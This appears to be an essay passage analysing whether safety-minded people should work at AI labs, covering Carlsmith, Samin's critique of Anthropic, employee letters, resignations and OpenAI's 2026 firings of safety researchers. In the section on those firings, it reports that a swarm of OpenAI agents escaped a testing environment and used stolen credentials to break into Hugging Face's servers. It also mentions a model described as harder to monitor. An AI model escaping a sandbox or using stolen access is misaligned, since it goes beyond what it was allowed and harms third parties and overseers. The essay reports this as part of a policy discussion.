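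Carlsmith also claims that he could be right to work at the company even if its overall effect were harmful, provided his own work did good. In a footnote, he argues that an employee normally strengthens whatever her company is doing, so at a harmful company she should start by assuming that her own effect is harmful too. Her particular work may do enough good to outweigh that harm, as long as she allows for bias in judging her own case. Even then, a moral rule might forbid her to take part, or she might have to consider what would happen if everyone who reasoned as she does made the same choice. Carlsmith does not try to settle these two questions. He relies on a reasonably strong intuition that some people he knows at AI companies are right to be there.

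This is a weak answer to the moral objection, since a critic would expect someone with friends at the labs to have that intuition. The practical side of Carlsmith's argument is also uncertain. He acknowledges that most of the danger may come from AIs that disobey their guidelines, in which case better guidelines would do little to reduce it.

### Samin's charges against Anthropic

If Anthropic is less trustworthy than its staff believe, the argument for joining it is weaker. In a long 2025 critique, the AI safety campaigner Mikhail Samin argued that it is less trustworthy, and concluded that it behaves much more like an ordinary frontier lab than a company that exists to make AI go well. Some of his charges are much easier to check than others.

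Anyone can compare versions of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy. An early one promised to manage the company's finances so it could afford a pause in training, and Samin points out that later versions dropped this promise without listing the change. In October 2024, Anthropic also removed a promise to define the tests for each safety level before it trained models at the level below, and acknowledged this only in a later version. In May 2025, a week before a major release, it narrowed its protections against theft by its own employees. Carlsmith had not studied these changes in detail and thought they might have been reasonable, but he took them as a sign of how little a voluntary policy can be relied on when competition gets tougher. Anthropic's larger retreat in 2026 supports his view.

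The evidence also supports the charge about secret non-disparagement agreements. An Anthropic co-founder had said some of the old agreements were unclear about whether people could reveal that they had signed. Neel Nanda said the one he signed explicitly forbade it.

It is harder to establish whether Anthropic broke a promise not to push the frontier of AI capabilities. According to Samin, two early investors, Dustin Moskovitz and Nishad Singh, had the impression that it had made one. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and said the model outperformed its peers on most common tests. Some employees have said the earlier restraint was a strategy at the time and that nobody had promised to keep to it. Carlsmith finds the investors' impression troubling, but he notes that Anthropic had held back at some disadvantage to itself, which suggests its reluctance was genuine while it lasted.

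Samin, relying largely on unnamed sources, says that Anthropic tried to weaken and even kill California's SB 1047. The public record shows that Anthropic asked for substantial amendments. By Samin's count, it got five in full and three in part, and one was refused, yet it never formally supported the bill. He also says that Anthropic reduced its opposition after its own staff pushed back, and that it behaved better than other labs only because of this internal pressure. If he is right, this is one of the better examples of employees changing a lab's conduct, and it comes from a hostile critic. But the claim rests on anonymous sources, and Anthropic also had outside reasons to compromise.

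Samin asks employees to stop advancing the technology or to press the company for stronger governance. The second request makes sense only if staff have some influence, so on this point he is more hopeful than Elmore.

### Lending credibility and the job board dispute

A respected researcher who joins a lab may lead other people to trust it more than they should. Carlsmith accepts that joining Anthropic signals some approval, and he published his disagreements with the company partly to make that signal more accurate. That works for a well-known writer, but an engineer unknown outside the company also adds to its reputation for employing careful people and has no comparable way to publicize any reservations.

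The same worry lay behind a dispute over the 80,000 Hours job board. Ellen had privately complained to the organisation that it listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety when some were for IT support, ordinary software engineering or product management. It removed one of the positions he had flagged. Then, in July 2024, Raemon publicly argued for dropping OpenAI altogether (*80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, 2024). The company had failed to deliver the computing power it promised and had silenced former staff, so Raemon saw no reason to keep sending it free recruits. He accepted that some people might do good work there, but he thought they would need unusual skill and judgement, which a job board cannot select for.

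Conor Barnes, who ran the board, replied the same day. He too had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to preventing a catastrophe, but he did not regard a listing as an endorsement. The board had already cut its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work. He argued that even a reckless company wants to stop rivals from stealing its models, and that the world benefits if it succeeds. He thought the safety jobs were worth filling even if the people in them had little power.

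They then argued about whether job descriptions could be trusted. Raemon put a 60% chance on one advertised alignment job being mostly about making models more capable. Barnes did not expect OpenAI to lie outright about what a team did. He said he would reconsider if a team published no relevant safety research within about a year, or if OpenAI gave it a goal less focused on safety. These are sensible tests, but by the time a team fails them, someone has already spent a year in the job. Barnes conceded that the listings might imply endorsement after all and that the warning beside them needed updating.

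The 80,000 Hours job board's choices about AI employers matter more now that it has stopped posting mid-career and senior roles in global health, animal welfare and climate change (*Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board*, 2026).

### Being changed by the job

Elmore thinks people who join a lab to influence it end up being influenced by it instead. Critics of the job board gave the example of one critic's friend, who had thought hard about his work at OpenAI and decided it was good for safety. A few months after quitting, he was horrified by concerns he had previously dismissed. This is a single second-hand story, but it illustrates well why value drift is hard to detect from inside.

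Carlsmith hoped that publishing his views before he joined Anthropic would give him some protection, and he planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed with the company. He would not promise to resist every change of mind, since his new colleagues might be right about some things. Samin suggests that employees take the more demanding precaution of writing down in advance what evidence would make them leave.

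Carlsmith's decision to accept equity in Anthropic drew a sharper objection. One reader thought that someone whose work might lead him to judge a model unsafe should not stand to lose a fortune by saying so. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real and that refusing the equity would remove much of it, but he did not want to turn down so large a sum casually. He wanted to be able to donate, and he also mentioned security, his family and the freedom to fund his own projects. He decided to accept the equity for the time being and reconsider as his role became clearer.

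Another Anthropic employee said he hardly noticed his equity when he argued internally for things that would cost the company money. He thought his friends and his status there were more likely to bias him. A reader replied that people cannot see everything that sways them. Someone else suggested that an employee with equity might persuade colleagues more easily, because a call for caution would cost her money too. That may be true for an ordinary engineer, but it is a poor defence of holding equity for anyone who decides whether a model is safe to release.

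### Speaking freely

Elmore thinks the worst effect of lab jobs is that they limit what people are willing to say in public. Employees have confidentiality agreements, and outsiders may keep quiet because they want a job at a lab or have friends at one. Her opponents reply that working at a lab can make people better informed and give their warnings more weight.

Carlsmith negotiated what he could publish before he joined Anthropic. The company has to approve what he writes about his work there, but he can publish freely on other subjects as long as he makes clear that he speaks for himself. He said he would regard it as a strong reason to leave if the job kept him from writing what he wanted. His statement explaining these terms is some evidence that they work, because he showed it to Anthropic's communications staff beforehand and it still says the company might help cause human extinction.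 However, few recruits have the standing to obtain such terms, and employee contracts can't help with the silence of people who only hope to be hired.

### Draining talent from outside work

Carlsmith concedes most of the last objection, that Anthropic already employs too much of the AI safety field's talent. People who work together may come to think alike and hesitate to criticise their employer, and the whole field suffers if the company goes wrong. He joined anyway because he thought his project would go better there than anywhere else. Shlegeris's reasoning about the ten people also supports spreading safety staff more widely, since an additional person adds less at a company that already has many.

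Elmore would rather have safety-minded people outside all the labs, campaigning for regulation and a halt. Carlsmith also wants governments to restrain AI development, but he argues that someone must learn how to make advanced AI safe, partly because that work is the purpose of a pause. He adds that labs can support restraint by sharing credible evidence of danger and backing suitable laws.

### Which disagreements are moral

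Much of this disagreement is factual. Elmore predicts that almost nothing would change at the labs if all the safety-minded staff quit, while Shlegeris expects that even ten of them could make a substantial difference. They cannot both be right, but nobody has a good way to measure how much influence these employees have. Whether Anthropic makes the race worse and how much equity distorts a person's judgement are also factual questions.

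The moral disagreement is about whether someone may join a company that imposes a grave risk on people who never agreed to it, if her work there reduces that risk. A person could accept all of Carlsmith's predictions and still refuse the job. The dispute over equity is also partly moral. People who agree about how much bias equity causes can still disagree about how much personal wealth someone in a position of public trust should give up to avoid that bias.

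Elmore's position is partly strategic as well as moral. She wants the public to regard building ever larger models as wrong, largely because she expects public pressure to stop the labs sooner than research can make their products safe. Carlsmith also supports a halt if governments can enforce it well. If Elmore could show him that safety-minded employees like him were making a halt less likely, he would have a reason to leave by his own standards.

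## Employee action and company responses in 2026

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitments in its responsible scaling policy to pause even if its rivals did not. Semafor reported that Anthropic made the change to avoid slowing its development.

A lab that stops alone may lose customers and researchers to competitors, and someone else may build the dangerous model anyway. But this was equally true in 2023, and the pledge was valuable mainly because it committed the lab to stopping even if that put it at a disadvantage.

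The change also weakened the position of employees, who can no longer point to the rule and must instead persuade executives that a pause is a good idea. Anthropic did not need employees' agreement because the board could approve changes to the policy.

It is hard to know what the staff thought. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher, resigned on 9 February with a two-page letter warning that "the world is in peril". He was one of at least four senior people who publicly left OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI within about a week, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). Their reasons varied, and Sharma's warning is too broad to count as a protest against the new policy.

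### OpenAI's political activities

In a more encouraging example, 80,000 Hours says that current OpenAI employees raised concerns about the company's political activities "publicly and privately", and that this led to "meaningful clarifications and commitments". But it does not say which activities they objected to, what OpenAI promised or when, and it cites no source for the claim.

Without those details, nobody can tell whether the staff won a new promise or a restatement of existing policy. Journalists or politicians may also have been pressing OpenAI. The example appears on a page that promotes career advice to lab employees, among others, so 80,000 Hours had a reason to choose encouraging cases. The claim may well be true, since private complaints often leave little public trace. But it is much weaker evidence than OpenAI's retreat over exit agreements in 2024, when the company wrote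 to former employees to release them.

### The Pacing the Frontier letter

In late July 2026, employees of several frontier labs published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. A day later it had 1,224 signatories, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He called *Pacing the Frontier* the most important open letter in years.

The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for a coordinated slowdown in AI development. They noted that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If that happened, AI might improve faster than anyone could understand or control it, and society might need to buy time. But competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist.

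The letter's signatories asked only for the ability to arrange a slowdown, although NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) later described the letter as calling for a slowdown itself. This limited request allowed people with quite different views to sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI thought humanity had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. His colleague Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures, did not know whether one would ever be necessary, but thought it would be negligent to have no plan.

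Andrew Trask compared an early list of signatories with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn. Anthropic had the most signatories, 546, and the highest share of its staff, 9.8%. OpenAI had 350 signatories (3.3%), and Google DeepMind had 199 (1.9%).

These shares are low compared with the 97% of OpenAI staff who demanded Altman's return in 2023, and this time nobody was threatening to leave. But LinkedIn's totals include people in every kind of job, and senior researchers signed at a much higher rate. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, along with several of the company's other co-founders and Jan Leike, who also works there. Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed too. xAI, by then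 part of SpaceX, was absent.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. OpenAI said the world might at some point need to pace AI development and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said its research, published the month before, pointed to the same need.

It is hard to attribute these endorsements to staff pressure, because a chief executive who signs his employees' petition may have been persuaded by them or may have agreed all along. Endorsing the letter also required little of the companies, since it asked only the government to act. For Anthropic, the endorsement fit well with the February decision. It is consistent to believe that pausing alone is useless and that a coordinated pause is essential, but that position also shifts responsibility for stopping from the company to governments.

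Jasmine Wang, a program manager on OpenAI's safety team, coined the letter's term "pacing", according to a later letter she wrote with two colleagues. Mowshowitz thought that avoiding words like "pause" and "shutdown" was one of the main reasons so many people could sign.

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, found the result decent by the standards of 2024 but too soft. He objected to its opening statement that AI could make the future dramatically better but that this is not guaranteed. He wrote that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. If engineers disagreed that much about a bridge, he argued, the authorities would close it immediately, and nobody would introduce the problem by praising the better commutes the bridge might bring.

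Soares also thought the phrase "emerging risks" was evasive because readers could take it to mean recent hacking incidents, while signatories could privately mean the replacement of humanity. He doubted that security measures or oversight would help much once AI was rapidly improving itself. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was deliberately ambiguous but defended it as necessary to get so many signatures. However, the ambiguity makes the number of signatures a poor measure of how many signatories would support an actual slowdown.

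The government's response is hard to connect to the letter. By mid-October Anthropic had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The pledge covers checks on individual companies, whereas the letter asked for tools to control the pace of the whole field. By then the government had other reasons to want outside checks, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that summer that their models had broken into real computer systems.

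### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the main stage of building a model, rather than on a safety team. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards self-improving superintelligence. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

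Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) also named Evan Hubinger, an alignment lead at the company, who backed him within hours. Hubinger put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling systems smarter than their makers. In Hirschman's terms, Coxon's exit gave employees who stayed an occasion to use their voice, and their support may have led the public to take his warning more seriously.

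Senator Bernie Sanders quickly agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. The News International credited the resignation with bringing senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune together on a bill that would let federal regulators demand safety tests and block dangerous models. That claim is doubtful because the article appeared four days after Coxon's posts, and senators from both parties would normally need longer to agree on such a bill. Coxon may have drawn attention to the bill, but Congress had not passed it by December.

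Some members of Congress were also already worried. Andy Ogles (2026), who chairs a House subcommittee on cybersecurity, had written to Altman on 31 July about the Hugging Face break-in. Representative Greg Casar (2026) wrote on 10 August and later called OpenAI's reply "insufficient". The day after Coxon's announcement, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) sent Altman a long list of questions that did not mention Coxon.

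Blumenthal did, however, rely on information from another employee, Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher who still worked at OpenAI. The company had just released GPT-6 Astra and disclosed that the model was "less monitorable" than earlier ones, meaning that people would find it harder to follow its reasoning. Blumenthal cited a public post by Korbak as his source for this. Korbak had provided useful evidence without resigning, and he had leaked nothing because OpenAI had already disclosed the problem.

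The companies made their most concrete promises that month about outside evaluators. Anthropic committed to stronger independent assessment, and on 12 September Altman said OpenAI would follow. He promised evaluators "employee-like access" to its internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Coxon's resignation probably added to the pressure. But NPR linked Altman's promise to alarm over the Hugging Face attack, which had also contributed to Coxon's decision to leave, so the effects of the resignation and the attack are hard to separate.

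### The October firings at OpenAI

Less than three weeks after Altman's promise, OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three worked on safety, and two had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident.

In that incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a testing environment. They used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers and get information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, the nonprofit run by Buck Shlegeris, examine some of its records, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the investigation.

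OpenAI said that the three had repeatedly broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the violations went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. It denied firing anyone for raising concerns. It did not publicly say what information they had mishandled or how.

The researchers gave their side on 8 October in a four-page letter and in separate posts:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him over the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
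- Balesni said that the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.
- Wang said that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She had received that access for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department had not done so.

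According to Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*), they also denied leaking to *The Information*, which had published an article about Astra's monitoring problems on 1 September.

Both sides could be partly right. The three may have broken rules that OpenAI enforces less strictly against people who cause it less trouble. Wang herself says she had access to an inbox she no longer needed, although she blames the IT department. Balesni challenged OpenAI to put its specific concerns in writing, and until it does, outsiders cannot judge whether any violations were serious. OpenAI may have legal reasons for keeping these details private, but its silence also means other employees cannot tell exactly what to avoid.

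The case points to a danger for staff who work with outside evaluators. They have to share enough for the evaluator to find problems, but their employer decides how much is too much. California's whistleblower law may not protect them, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of their company.

In their letter, the researchers urged OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor its models, honour its promise to bring in outside evaluators and keep safety discussions open. OpenAI replied that it agreed with these recommendations. According to NPR, an unnamed research leader told staff in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed. OpenAI nonetheless kept its critics out of the company.

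### METR's access and the freedom to speak

The three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or restrict what outside evaluators could see. OpenAI did not end its work with METR. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the four organisations that would send "embedded" assessors into the company.

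METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run and use the run's monitoring records and saved versions of the model. OpenAI also provisionally agreed to a second assessment, which would cover the systems that monitor its models. This access is substantial, and Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed it in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, noting that nobody had forced OpenAI to grant it.

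He also thought they clearly fell short of Altman's September promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access. She said only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards yet existed for this kind of assessment and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

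The rules for Apollo Research matter most to an employee with something to report. OpenAI has approved a list of staff whom Apollo may talk to. If anyone else contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. These rules do little to help an employee who wants to raise a problem privately, since OpenAI would learn of the contact before any substantive conversation.

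Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access", and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. In early November, METR released a report on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own model development, which prompted new calls for regulation. Embedded evaluators can therefore publicize uncomfortable facts without an employee having to resign, if the company gives them enough access.

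It is less clear how far the firings silenced people at OpenAI. The three researchers wrote that their former colleagues were afraid to speak, and Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next". They had an interest in saying so, but the fear is plausible, since their colleagues had seen three safety researchers fired without a full explanation. Employees who were afraid would also be unlikely to say so publicly.

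### The November statement on Anthropic

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declared that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The signatories accused the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. They also said it used its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the Center for AI Safety cited the February policy change as evidence and accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

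The signatories were an impressive but mixed group, including Soares, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Verdon is unlikely to want Anthropic to restore its pledge to pause. The signatories all distrusted a company that might treat its own dominance as good for the world, but they did not have to agree on what would make it safe.

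Some former insiders at frontier labs had reached similar conclusions. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, said that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Coxon joined more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the share listing to demand a ban on AI that builds more powerful AI. Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company, which by then had more than 5,000 employees, had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

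An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to create a "race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision of AI that puts safety and people at the centre. Anthropic had also used the phrase "race to the top" in 2023, when its scaling policy still included the promise to pause.
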